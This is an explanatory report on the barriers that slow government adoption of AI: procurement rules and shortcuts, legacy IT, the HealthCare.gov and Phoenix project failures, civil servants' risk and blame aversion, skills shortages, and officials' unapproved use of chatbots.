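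The method assumes that a death affects contracts only through the bureau's competence. If the person who died had been running a contract, some of the delay would come from the loss of a staff member. The study also measures only what happens after an award, so it doesn't estimate how much faster a competent office could sign a contract. It doesn't directly test the effect of giving buyers more discretion, but it suggests that the effect depends on how competent they are, and GAO's interviews show that many agencies lack AI experts.

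Decarolis and colleagues note that the European Union's 2014 procurement directives gave public buyers more discretion, and that recent European policy treats formal qualifications for buyers as a necessary response. European purchases can be slow too. According to an older report by the Italian business site FIRSTonline, Consip tenders took up to 25 months from preparation to contract, about as long as the slowest VA awards. Those tenders set up central contracts that many public bodies could then use without repeating the wait.

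Central purchasing may save money even for public bodies that do not use it. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, a later study of Consip, found sizeable savings at bodies that kept buying elsewhere after Consip entered the market.

### Ways around the rules

In 2025 the US government showed how quickly it could get around its own purchasing rules. GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April to negotiate terms once for the whole government, and by August it had reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ProPublica reports that such deals priced ChatGPT at $1, Google's Gemini at 47 cents and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 42 cents. At those prices an agency hardly needs a budget request, and because GSA has already agreed the terms, the agency can order without running its own competition.

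The military used another route, called other transaction agreements. Congress allows certain agencies to sign these agreements, which mostly fall outside the FAR and were meant to attract companies that do not usually work for the government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded agreements of this kind to four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. GAO warns that using them can reduce accountability and transparency compared with ordinary contracts.

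FedRAMP 20x, a reform of the federal security review for cloud services, aims to make approval faster. It no longer requires suppliers to have a federal agency sponsor their product or to build a separate version for government. A company can therefore seek approval for its ordinary commercial service before any agency has decided to buy it.

The FAR is also getting shorter. An April 2025 executive order directed officials to keep only the provisions that a statute requires or that are needed for simplicity, effective purchasing, or economic and national security.

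The administration did all this with powers it already had. A programme manager who wants one forecasting system may still wait two years for a contract award, while the White House and the heads of large agencies can make AI available to hundreds of thousands of employees in a few months. That weakens the case for relying on purchasing rules to preserve human judgment. If political leaders believed a rival was gaining an advantage from AI, they could remove much of the delay just when officials needed it to protect them from pressure. The Department of Defense has already used the route with the fewest rules.

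A few parts of the process would be harder to remove. Congress controls the budget cycle and the Paperwork Reduction Act, and federal guidance still directs agencies to obtain an authorization to operate before they deploy an AI system. A department that buys ChatGPT for a dollar has also only made individual use official, which is well short of institutional adoption. GAO considers it too early to tell which of the new approaches will work best, and found that agencies were not systematically recording what they learned from their purchases.

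### Free offers and weaker review

ProPublica compares the OneGov prices with an earlier gift from Microsoft. After cyberattacks in the early 2020s linked to Russia, China and Iran, the company promised the US government $150 million in technical services and offered agencies a free security upgrade. Once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor was so costly and awkward that they had little choice but to pay for a more expensive subscription when the free period ended. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only aim was to meet an urgent request from the administration.

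AI suppliers may not follow the same plan, but their incentives are similar. GSA warns agencies that AI usage costs can grow quickly and advises them to set limits. Leaving a supplier would also be slow, since an agency that got its first system through a quick central agreement might need a full competition and new security approvals to replace it.

Security review has meanwhile lost staff. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, made FedRAMP an early target, and the programme says it now works "with an absolute minimum of support staff". Former employees told ProPublica it was now little more than a rubber stamp. Even before the cuts, FedRAMP had authorised the Microsoft product after five years, despite serious reservations about its security, partly because it lacked the resources to continue the review. GSA replies that the programme now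 has stronger oversight and accountability.

With fewer government reviewers, FedRAMP relies more on outside assessors, who are paid by the companies whose products they assess. FedRAMP was worried enough about this arrangement to create a back channel for concerns that assessors might leave out of their official reports. GSA denies that the arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for assessors who meet professional standards. It says that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risks themselves, but many agencies lack the staff to do so.

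A determined government can still drop a supplier. By April 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Brookings describes as a first for a US company. The dispute was about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the alleged political leanings of Anthropic's models. About eight months earlier, GSA had made those models available across the government.

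## How do old systems and failed projects hold governments back?

After an agency has bought an AI system and approved its security, it still has to connect the new system to the ones it already runs. Many of these are legacy systems, meaning old systems still in use that are expensive to maintain, hard to change or no longer supported by their suppliers.

For GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), auditors asked 24 large US agencies which three systems they most needed to modernise. The auditors scored the 69 systems the agencies named on features such as age, cost and security, and identified the 11 in the worst condition. These 11 are between 23 and 60 years old, and agencies use them to process taxes, manage defence contracts and operate dams. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses that agencies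 cannot fix without modernising the systems.

The hardware is often fairly new. In five of the 11 systems, the oldest machine is at most three years old, and one 51-year-old Treasury tax system has no hardware older than six months. GAO criticised agencies for their old machines in 1980. In these five cases, agencies have replaced the machines but kept the software, which is much harder to replace.

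### How an old system blocks a new one

Suppose the imaginary finance ministry wants to feed tax data into its AI forecasting system every month. It first has to find the data. Income tax may be in one system and company tax in another, with different codes for the same taxpayer. For its *State of digital government review* (2025), Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, gathered the views of more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. Of those surveyed, 70 percent said their data was not well coordinated, could not easily move between systems or did not give them one reliable version of the facts. Only 27 percent thought their data infrastructure gave them a full view of their operations.

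The ministry then needs a way to get the data out. Old systems often lack an application programming interface (API), the usual way for modern programs to request information from one another. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, still runs systems written in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and they need extra software before they can share data through an API. Where nobody has built a connection, staff transfer the data by hand. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a British benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the details into several old systems.

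An agency also needs people who know what the old program does. Fewer and fewer people can work with COBOL, and GAO reports that agencies may have to pay a premium for those who can. After decades of changes, the code may be the only complete record of how an agency applies its rules. The few people who understand it also keep the system running, so they have to divide their time between daily operations and any new project.

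New software would not remove every obstacle to sharing data. Some of the bodies that report to Britain's environment ministry regard their data as their own and resist sharing it, according to DSIT. Other officials fear being blamed if the data they share turns out to be wrong. But an agency can sometimes build one narrow connection without replacing all the old systems behind it. The Home Office and Britain's driver licensing agency created a service that lets 41 police forces call up a driver's licence photo at the roadside, which makes some checks up to 66 percent faster.

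These obstacles matter most for AI that works with an agency's own records, such as a forecasting model or a system that assesses benefit claims. They matter less for general advice, since a minister can ask a chatbot to compare two pension reforms without connecting it to the pension database.

### Where the money goes

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology (IT), and agencies typically report spending about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. GAO does not know how much of that 80 percent goes to legacy technology, because the White House budget office does not require agencies to report it. The 11 worst systems together cost about $754 million a year to run, which is less than 1 percent of total IT spending.

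Private firms also spend most of their technology budgets on upkeep. DSIT puts the share at 67 to 70 percent in heavily regulated industries and about 60 percent among firms that lead in digital technology. Several large British public bodies spend 70 to 85 percent. If the American and British figures measure roughly the same thing, the US government has perhaps 20 percent of its technology budget left for anything new, compared with 30 to 40 percent for the private firms.

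DSIT estimates that legacy systems made up 28 percent of the systems in British central government departments in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2023. About 15 percent of those surveyed could not estimate the share in their own organisation, so the small rise may not be real. DSIT also notes that most private firms define legacy more broadly, and that government's share would be higher under that definition.

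A legacy system often costs three to four times as much to maintain as a modern one. Replacing it should therefore save money, but British budgets favour new programmes, which ministers can announce. Few voters notice when a department replaces a database that still works. Half of those surveyed said that money set aside for fixing legacy systems frequently goes to something else. The driver licensing agency, for example, delayed its modernisation because it had to pay for changes in electric vehicle policy. A senior leader in the health service told DSIT that each year's budget exercises "always end up deprioritising the 'fix the stack' work".

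Accounting rules add to the bias. British departments find it easier to get capital funding, meant for buying or building assets, than money for day-to-day spending. That worked when they bought their own machines. Suppliers now mostly sell cloud services and software, including AI, by subscription, which departments must pay for every year from their day-to-day budgets.

In *Public sector reform ‘will stall’ without legacy IT overhaul*, Horton (2026) reports that, according to the think tank Re:State, departments keep adding new technology on top of fragile old systems, which makes each later change more complicated and riskier.

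### How slowly agencies replace old systems

In 2019 GAO named the ten federal systems that most needed modernising. By February 2025 agencies had finished three. One of the other seven had no completion date, and the Department of Health and Human Services did not expect to finish its system until 2035. Agencies had made better progress on a longer list of 65 systems, with 28 finished and 34 under way.

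The Department of Veterans Affairs has made four attempts since 2001 to modernise its health records and abandoned the first three. It paused the fourth in 2023 because clinicians and veterans complained about the new system, which had reached five medical centres. In late 2024 it announced that it would resume. The Federal Aviation Administration takes more than 12 years on average to complete investments in air traffic control once they are planned, and it considers 105 of its 138 existing systems unsustainable or potentially so.

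Agencies also struggle to show that replacement pays for itself. Twenty-four projects with money from the Technology Modernization Fund were expected to save about $756 million in total but had saved $14.8 million by late 2023. Many were unfinished or recent, so the savings may still come.

Agencies had complete modernisation plans for only three of the 11 worst systems. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such plans, but GAO reports that Congress had not acted as of February 2026.

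### HealthCare.gov

The US health reform of 2010 required a marketplace in every state, where people could compare and buy private health insurance. If a state did not build its own, the federal government had to provide one. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, took responsibility for the website, HealthCare.gov.

HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), opened on 1 October 2013 and began to fail within two hours. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for CMS's parent department, interviewed 86 people and read thousands of documents to find out why. About 250,000 people used the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected, and only six managed to choose an insurance plan that day.

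Heavy traffic explains only part of this. Every visitor had to pass through one login system, which the contractor had built too small because it believed people could browse plans without an account. The jam at the login hid worse faults in the main software, because the programmers sent to fix them could not log in either.

CMS spent so long settling policy that it left too little time to build the site, and it kept changing the requirements well into 2013. No one person was in charge of the whole project. The parts arrived so late that nobody tested them all together. Outside reviewers and staff gave warnings, but managers were used to large projects going badly and did not see that this one was worse.

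CMS could have delayed the October launch. The law only required insurance cover to begin by January, though some staff thought it fixed the October date. CMS had earlier opened a website for Medicare's drug benefit three weeks late. But the agency's leaders never seriously discussed putting off the launch, because the White House had publicly promised October and some officials feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the reform.

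The security rules did not stop the launch. On 24 September the agency's chief information security officer warned that the main system lacked security testing. Three days later, to meet a political deadline, the head of CMS signed a six-month interim authorization to operate, on condition that the testing followed. Getting such an approval can hold up a small project for months.

CMS estimated that its six main contracts would cost $464 million when it awarded them. By early 2014, its estimate had risen to $824 million. Part of the increase paid for extra work. But the terms CMS had chosen for the contract with the largest overrun also required it to pay the contractor for the hours spent correcting defects.

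The site recovered within two months. CMS brought in outside experts, put staff and contractors in one team and cut the work to what mattered most. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. The inspector general concluded that the most serious cause of the failure was a lack of clear leadership.

### Phoenix

In 2009 Canada set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. The new system, Phoenix, would automate much of the work, and a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, with 460 employees would replace about 1,200 pay advisors in government departments. The government expected to save C$70 million a year.

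Unlike the managers at CMS, the Phoenix managers had a clear priority, to stay within budget and on schedule. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces much of the damage to that choice. The government had approved C$155 million for the software, but in 2012 the contractor, IBM, put the cost at C$274 million. The department in charge did not consider asking for more money. Instead, its Phoenix managers removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including back-pay processing, and reduced testing and staff.

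Officials planned to try Phoenix with one department, but cancelled the trial in June 2015 because the system had major defects and there was no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. The pay centre was struggling too. Before the change, an advisor handled 184 employees' files on average. Officials expected each advisor to handle 400 with Phoenix, but by July 2015 advisors in Miramichi were handling about 150 each with the old system.

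Less than two weeks before Phoenix launched in February 2016, the consultancy Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments and run the old system alongside the new one as a backup. The Phoenix managers went ahead without considering this advice. Only those managers reported to the department's top official on the project, so the official had no independent source of bad news.

By April 2017, about half of the employees had errors in their pay. Two months later, outstanding errors totaled more than C$520 million, counting both underpayments and overpayments. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

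Phoenix was also at risk of becoming a legacy system soon after its launch. Its managers had made no plan to upgrade the commercial software it was built on, which the supplier expected to stop supporting in 2018.

Canada is now replacing Phoenix, the pay system it brought in to replace an older one. It expects all departments to move to the new system, Dayforce, by March 2031, at a cost of more than C$4.2 billion, according to The Canadian Press' *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026). That estimate leaves out what departments will spend on the move. More than 233,000 pay transactions were still backlogged in September 2025, and auditors fear that uncorrected errors will carry over into Dayforce. Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026) reports that the government has also been slow to simplify its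 pay rules and is having Dayforce customised to handle the complicated ones.

PIPSC (2026), a union of public-sector professionals, estimates that the government has spent nearly C$5 billion since 2017 dealing with Phoenix's failures. The union wants more in-house staff, so it has reason to stress the cost. If its figure is right, the government has spent about seventy times the annual savings it had hoped for.

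### Do public projects fail more often than private ones?

HealthCare.gov and Phoenix are famous partly because governments investigated them in public. A company whose payroll project fails can often write off the loss without a public investigation. Counting well-known disasters will therefore make governments look worse than firms even if both fail equally often. Public scrutiny also has limits. The union PSAC's *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix* objects to a recommendation by Canada's Treasury Board to stop publicly reporting what Phoenix costs.

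DSIT finds that digital projects in the British government's portfolio of major projects are 60 percent more likely than the wider portfolio to have a "red" rating, the worst one, and that only 9 percent have a "green" one. This compares government IT with other government projects, such as construction, so it suggests that large IT projects are hard, but not that firms do them better.

A fair comparison would need public and private projects of similar size and purpose, the same definition of failure, and mandatory reporting of failures. Size matters because a firm can often start with a few customers, while CMS opened HealthCare.gov to the public in dozens of states on the same day. Private contractors also built much of HealthCare.gov and Phoenix, so neither project was purely public.

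Some causes of these failures do seem more common in government. Politicians announce dates before anyone knows how long the work will take. The Treasury Board set Phoenix's budget in 2009, three years before IBM had finished planning the work. Firms have deadlines and fixed budgets too, but a chief executive can usually change them without a public fight. Governments may plausibly fail more often for these reasons, but neither the audits nor the British ratings establish that they do.

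### What very large overruns mean for a cautious official

An official deciding whether to replace an old system needs to know both how likely a failure is and how bad it could be. The six HealthCare.gov contracts illustrate the problem. The combined figures for the last four contracts can be calculated from the totals.

| HealthCare.gov contracts | First estimate | Early 2014 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
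| Main marketplace software | $58 million | $207 million | 257% |
| Hub for federal data | $69 million | $180 million | 161% |
| Other four together | $337 million | $437 million | 30% |
| All six | $464 million | $824 million | 78% |

Two of the six contracts made up about a quarter of the original value but almost three quarters of the increase. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, extreme cases are large enough to dominate the total. Six contracts from one troubled project are not enough to establish that IT overruns in general follow this pattern.

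The Pareto distribution is a simple model of project costs. Let *x* be a project's final cost as a multiple of its budget, and let the chance of exceeding *x* be 1/*x*^*a*, for *x* of at least 1. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. With an illustrative *a* of 1.5, half of all projects would cost less than about 1.6 times their budget, but one in 32 would cost more than ten times its budget, and the average would be three times. If overruns had the same median but followed a thin-tailed exponential distribution, only about one project in 40,000 would exceed ten times its budget.

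An official's own experience is a poor guide to cost overruns. Someone who has run four projects has probably seen mostly modest overruns and will budget too little for the fifth. Adding a margin based on the average overrun of those four does not help much, because such a small sample will rarely include one of the disasters that raise the true average.

In the Pareto model, a project that has already cost twice its budget and is still unfinished will on average end at six times its budget, compared with a little under three times in the thin-tailed model. Managers who see a large overrun and assume that the worst is over may be wrong, because most of the cost may still be ahead. The usual advice to stop and reassess therefore becomes more valuable as costs rise.

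Caution is reasonable under these conditions, particularly for a payroll or benefits agency that cannot suspend payments while it repairs a new system. But the old system may also fail or become impossible to maintain. Agencies often do better to make each step smaller. For HealthCare.gov's second enrolment period, CMS cut about half of the features its managers had asked for. GAO attributes the Federal Aviation Administration's long delays partly to projects that the agency did not divide into manageable segments. But splitting a project limits the damage only if the parts can work separately, and much of the trouble at HealthCare.gov came from how its parts fitted together.

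Failures like the Phoenix payroll system give officials a reason to prefer AI tools that work alongside old systems over projects that replace them. A failed chatbot trial costs little and doesn't interrupt anyone's pension payments. Fear of another Phoenix may therefore delay AI in payroll and benefits for many years but hardly slow its use in advising senior officials.

### Can AI remove the barrier?

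AI can now rewrite code far faster than people can, so old systems may not hold governments back for as long. One way to replace an old system is to port it, which means moving it to another language or platform without changing what it does. In July 2026 the software developer Jarred Sumner described porting 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day.

A benefits system is much harder to port. A developer can compare a ported program with the original, release it when it is ready and correct remaining errors in the next version. A benefits agency has to pay the right amounts on fixed dates, and a mistake may leave someone without rent money. Its program may depend on data from several other agencies and contain rules that no current employee can explain. The old program may also contain errors, which a faithful copy would preserve.

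The Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits, has planned to use AI on its COBOL systems. One of the agency's systems, 45 years old at the time, was among the ten most critical on GAO's 2019 list. In February 2025 the agency was still modernising it and expected to need at least two more years. GAO withholds the systems' names for security reasons, so its list doesn't show whether the AI plan covers this one. Information from February 2025 also can't show what AI has contributed since.

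The time AI saves on a project depends on how much of the work is writing code. If coding takes a share *f* of the time and AI does it *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the original time. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a ten-year project and AI does it ten times faster. The project would then take 7.3 years, and it would still take seven if coding were instant. AI could save more time by also speeding up other work, such as explaining old code or writing tests.

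Faster coding would have done little about the main causes of either failure. CMS lacked a leader who could see the whole project, and one of its officials later said that it had needed "an organizational surge" rather than a technological one. AI might have helped Phoenix a great deal by making the missing functions cheap enough to build within the budget, but it would not have made managers listen to Gartner or trained the new pay advisors. Although Dayforce is existing commercial software, Canada expects the move to it to last until 2031, with a backlog to clear and complicated pay rules to accommodate.

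An agency may also find it hard to check that the AI's new version follows the same rules if nobody on its staff can read the old COBOL. It can run both systems side by side for several months and investigate every payment that differs, as Gartner advised for Phoenix, but a rule that applies to a few hundred widows a year may not come up in that time. Officials who skip the comparison to meet a deadline would be trusting the AI to have reproduced the rules correctly, before the new system had given them any advice.

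## Are civil servants unusually averse to risk?

Officials who watched a project like Phoenix fail have good reason to be careful with the next one. Civil servants also have a more general reputation for avoiding risk, and people often fail to distinguish three explanations for it. Cautious people may choose public jobs. Agencies may punish visible failures more than they reward successes, so that even bold officials learn to reject new projects. Or agencies may lack staff who can tell a good tool from a bad one, so officials turn down what they cannot judge.

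A government that wanted to adopt AI quickly would have to recruit different people, change what happens to officials after a failure, or hire experts, depending on which explanation applies.

### Do cautious people choose public jobs?

Most research on this question relies on self-reports. Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2012), in *Public Sector Employees*, instead studied people's choices between real rewards. In 2000, a Dutch survey of working conditions offered each participant a choice of a gift certificate, a national lottery ticket or a donation to charity, each worth 25 guilders (about €11). Of the 2,662 employees analysed, 48 percent of those in the private sector chose the lottery ticket, the risky option, compared with 35 percent of those in the public sector.

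About half of that gap comes from other differences between the two workforces. With controls for sex, age, income, education and several other characteristics, public employees were 6.6 points less likely than private ones to pick the ticket, down from 12.8 points without the controls. Sex alone would explain nearly three points of the original gap, because women made up 42 percent of the public employees and 18 percent of the private ones, and they were 11.6 points less likely than comparable men to pick the ticket.

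The gap was already present among recent hires, and public employees with longer service were no less likely to choose the ticket. This suggests that public jobs attract cautious people rather than make people cautious. But the survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a career.

Older studies mostly agree that civil servants are unusually averse to risk. Bellante and Link (1981), whose work Buurman and colleagues summarise, measured caution by habits such as wearing seat belts, buying insurance and not smoking, and found that cautious people were more likely to have public jobs. Several studies of a large German survey found that people who describe themselves as less willing to take risks were also more likely to have public jobs. Studies that asked how much people value job security had mixed results.

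Turning down a lottery ticket differs from turning down a software project because the survey participants were gambling with a small prize of their own, while an official risks public money and her reputation. Some people avoid lotteries because they dislike gambling or know that the odds are poor. The public employees in the sample also included teachers, hospital staff and welfare workers, so the result may not hold for a finance ministry. It could also understate the difference between the sectors, because private employees may already face more risk at work and be less keen to add to it.

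Public bodies don't seem to have a much more cautious culture than firms, although we would expect them to if cautious employees made organisations cautious. *Risk culture in public and private organizations* (Bozeman and Kingsley, 1998) surveyed managers on whether they thought their co-workers and superiors took risks and encouraged others to take them. The answers varied considerably between organisations, but were only weakly related to whether the organisation was public or private.

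Other features predicted risk culture much better. Organisations had a bolder culture where top managers trusted their employees and the mission was clear, and a more cautious one where there was more red tape, promotion depended little on performance, and elected officials were heavily involved.

The questionnaires measured perceptions, which could hide a real difference between the sectors, because a manager in a tax office might call a colleague daring for something that would be routine at a start-up. The results are also correlations. Still, these are all features of the organisation, not of the temperament of the people who join it, and a government could change some of them without replacing anyone.

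### Why an official might refuse a good project

Blame avoidance means choosing the option least likely to bring punishment if things go wrong, even when another has better expected results. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that it motivates politicians more than the hope of credit does. Voters have a negativity bias, reacting more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep risky questions off the agenda, pass difficult decisions to others, find scapegoats or join whichever side is winning. They may even give up the power to make a decision that could have won them credit.

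English local elections offer a test of the voters' side of this theory. In the 2000s the Audit Commission, an independent watchdog, rated the performance of every large English council from zero to four stars. In *Democracy and Government Performance*, Boyne, James and colleagues compared these ratings with the vote share of the parties in power, using 276 observations from 134 councils. They accounted for factors including earlier votes, local unemployment and council tax.

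Parties that ran a council rated zero or one star got 3.4 percentage points less of the vote than they would have with two stars. Three or four stars earned them only half a point more than two stars, too little to distinguish from zero. On these estimates, a council with two stars has little electoral reason to try a reform that will probably lift it to four but might drop it to one.

The evidence for negativity bias is weaker than it looks from those two numbers. The estimate for high ratings is imprecise, and a reward of two points would also fit the data. When Boyne and colleagues used a more detailed performance score instead of the stars, they found no significant effect from large improvements or large declines. Voters may have noticed the star ratings and ignored other performance information. They may also respond differently to something they can see for themselves, such as a new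 benefit.

Weaver's theory and the English elections are about politicians. Civil servants do not stand for election, but they work for people who do, and a minister who fears a scandal will want her officials to fear it too. In *The Blame Game*, Hood extends the theory to public organisations at every level, finding blame avoidance in how they present themselves, how they divide up responsibilities and which routines they follow. For example, an official who is nervous about an AI system can ask for a consultant's report, a committee and another round of review, each of which spreads the blame further and takes time.

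An example with invented numbers shows how this can block a good project. An official has to decide whether to approve an AI tool that checks benefit claims for errors. The tool has an 80 percent chance of working. If it works, the agency saves £10 million and she gets a line in her annual review, which she values at one point. If it fails, the agency loses £15 million and she faces an inquiry and a stalled career, which she values at minus ten points.

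| | Chance | Public | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works | 80% | +£10 million | +1 |
| The tool fails | 20% | −£15 million | −10 |
| Average result of approving | | +£5 million | −1.2 |

The public would gain £5 million on average, but the official would lose 1.2 points, so she refuses. The calculation assumes that she weighs gains and losses evenly, so she refuses without being averse to risk. An official who disliked risk would be even harder to persuade.

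The public can expect to gain if the tool has more than a 60 percent chance of working, but the official can expect to gain only if the chance is above 91 percent. She will therefore turn down every project whose chance of success falls between those figures, although each would be worth doing. A government that approved 100 tools like the one in the table could expect about 20 failures and still gain around £500 million, but an official who approved one of the failures could not offset it with the successes of the others.

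She faces no consequences for refusing in this example, because nobody holds an inquiry into a tool that an agency did not buy. Blame avoidance should therefore slow institutional adoption more than individual use, since an analyst can ask a chatbot for help without anyone's sign-off.

Blame avoidance can also lead officials to take very large risks. The managers of HealthCare.gov and Phoenix launched despite warnings rather than miss a deadline or ask for more money. Either would have drawn immediate criticism, whereas a failed launch was only a possibility. Fear of blame might explain these decisions if officials worry most about the failure people will notice first, but a cautious temperament does not.

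Some reluctance to adopt technology has causes other than aversion to risk. Brookings suggests that federal employees may have become more hesitant about AI because the Trump administration linked it to job cuts. An employee who expects a tool to replace her colleagues can oppose it even if she is certain it will work.

### Too few people who can judge the tools

The US government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016. According to Brookings, a little over 1,600 of the advertisements, just under 3 percent, explicitly mention AI. The share rose from zero in 2016 to around 8 percent in 2024, when there were 318 such advertisements. Part of the increase came from a campaign to hire AI specialists that began after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Early plans were to hire about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and 500 more over the following year.

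The campaign did not last. Brookings counts only 160 advertisements for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, compared with 318 in 2024. If both counts used the same method, the monthly rate has fallen by at least half.

The government also lost some of the specialists it already had. When the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in early 2025, new employees were the easiest to dismiss because they were still on probation, which can last three years. Many of the AI specialists were new, since at least a quarter of the AI job advertisements since 2016 had appeared from 2024 onwards. Staff also left the US Digital Service, and 18F faced cuts; both units brought technologists into government. Nobody has established how many AI specialists left.

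Job advertisements are a rough measure of expertise, because one advertisement may lead to several hires and someone hired as a data scientist may know a great deal about AI. Brookings also found that some recent advertisements for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption mentioned neither AI nor technology, which may deter the people the agency needs.

Britain has a similar shortage. The National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, reported in *Digital transformation in government* (2023) that digital professionals made up 4 percent of civil servants, compared with an average of 8 to 12 percent in industry. The civil service employed more than half a million people, so it would have needed at least 20,000 more specialists to reach 8 percent. Yet 37 percent of its recruitment campaigns for digital jobs failed, and it had about 4,100 digital vacancies in October 2022.

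The gap in ability may be smaller than the gap in staff, because governments hire contractors for much of this work. But an agency that relies on contractors still needs someone who can judge what they are selling. The National Audit Office was at least as worried about senior officials. Those without a technical background make most of the decisions about digital projects, including how much to spend and how to buy, and often lack the knowledge to make them well. Specialists who understand the problems struggle to get their attention.

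Low pay makes specialists harder to recruit. Brookings lists relatively low salaries, slow hiring, security clearances and limited prospects of promotion among the known obstacles. In the Dutch survey from 2000, 55 percent of public employees said their salary was too low for the work they did, compared with 42 percent of private employees. Governments have traditionally offered job security in place of high pay, which should appeal most to cautious people. The dismissals of 2025 weakened that offer, so an AI engineer who could earn more at a private company now has less reason to accept a federal salary.

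A shortage of experts makes blame avoidance worse. Suppose half of the tools offered to the benefits official have a 95 percent chance of working and the other half have a 65 percent chance, but she cannot tell which are which. She then has to treat each tool as having an 80 percent chance, and she refuses them all. If an expert could tell them apart, she would approve the better half. Using the savings and losses from the table, a better tool is worth £8.75 million to the public on average and a weaker one £1.25 million. The expert's advice would therefore bring in seven-eighths of the available benefit, even if the agency kept punishing failure as harshly.

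### Which explanation fits best

Temperament seems to be the weakest of the three explanations. The difference in risk aversion between public and private employees is probably real, but it is fairly small after accounting for other characteristics, and nobody has shown that it affects which technology an agency adopts. In Gallup's survey, public employees were about as likely as private ones to use AI at all. Trying a chatbot is not very risky, so this is only a mild test of risk aversion, but it does not suggest that public employees avoid new tools. The larger gaps are in frequent use and official strategy, which depend more on the organisation.

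The skills shortage has the most direct evidence. Auditors and researchers have counted the missing specialists, and officials told GAO that purchases were late because they could not get enough time from experts. Blame avoidance is plausible and fits the behaviour of officials who are cautious about one project and reckless about another, but the evidence for it comes mainly from voters and from managers' opinions of their colleagues. A better test would compare the later careers of officials whose projects failed with those of officials who never started one.

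These causes also differ in how quickly a government could change them. Replacing cautious people with bolder ones would take many years. The public employees in the Dutch survey had been with their organisation for 14 years on average.

Political leaders can reduce the fear of blame much faster, at least for the projects they care about. Technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings it was important that a supervisor explicitly gave them room to experiment. White House directives under both Biden and Trump often protected them from blame as well. The benefits official in the example would approve the tool if her penalty for failure fell from ten points to below four. She would also approve it if the minister began asking why she had not bought one, and the penalty for refusing rose above 1.2 points.

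A leader can promise only limited protection. The press, the auditors and the next government will judge a failure for themselves, and a career official may still be in her job long after the minister has gone. A leader's protection will therefore work better for projects that finish quickly than for replacing a payroll system over ten years.

Governments can hire a few hundred specialists in about a year, as the Biden administration planned to do, and can lose them even faster. Hiring 20,000, or teaching senior officials enough to question a supplier, would take much longer.

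Of the two quicker remedies, hiring experts can help officials check AI advice as well as buy the systems that produce it. Protection from blame makes officials more willing to approve a system but no better at evaluating it. A leader can offer that protection in a single memo, so officials may start approving AI advice long before they have anyone who can tell them whether it is right.

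## How does AI advice reach officials despite these barriers?

A minister needs only a web browser to ask a chatbot whether to raise benefits, while an agency that wants AI to assess benefit claims needs a contract, reliable data and a connection to the payment system.

In operational uses of AI, such as assessing claims, software handles thousands of cases and passes the results to other software. An official who wants advice can type in a question, read the answer and take whatever she finds useful into a meeting or a memo, without any computer systems having to exchange data. The barriers that delay operational AI for years therefore do much less to keep out advice, even though one piece of advice may concern a whole budget.

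### How far each barrier obstructs advice

Purchasing rules do little to keep AI advice from officials. The basic versions of the main chatbots are free, and officials who want a better model can pay for a month's subscription themselves. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* warns that when tools are this cheap, staff can skip the checks a central IT department would normally make.

Old systems may make the AI advice officials get worse, but they rarely stop officials from getting it. A chatbot cannot work out how many pensioners would lose money from a reform unless someone gives it the figures. An analyst can often paste in a summary table, which takes a few minutes and needs no API. If she cannot get the figures out of the old system, the chatbot will probably still answer from general knowledge.

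Security rules are the most serious obstacle. Officials may handle classified material only on separate networks, so a defence planner cannot lawfully paste a war plan into a public chatbot. But many policy questions contain nothing secret, and an official can often rephrase one that does to leave out the secret details. Agencies can block chatbots on their own networks, but not on an official's personal phone.

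Outright bans seem to stop few people from using AI. The consultancy KPMG (2025) surveyed Canadian public servants and found that 52 percent had not used AI for work. Only 12 percent of non-users, or about 6 percent of everyone surveyed, said their employer prohibited it. More non-users saw no benefit in AI or lacked the training to use it (30 percent each).

Fear of blame may even encourage an official to consult a chatbot, since it can find the mistake in her memo before her manager does. The risk of being found out gives her a reason to hide her use of AI, but not necessarily to stop.

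The shortage of experts does not stop officials from asking AI for advice either, though it makes the quality of the answers harder to judge. In KPMG's survey, 85 percent rated AI literacy among public employees as low, yet nearly half used AI at work.

### Staff who use AI without approval

"Shadow AI" usually means AI tools that employees use without their organisation's approval. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reports that 27 percent of government professionals use such tools, compared with 34 percent of professionals across industries. The figures come from a survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools, and Butler does not give the sample size. Butler says one cause is that government software takes a long time to buy and approve, while consumer tools are available at once. If so, the rules that delay official adoption also push staff towards tools their organisation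 has not approved.

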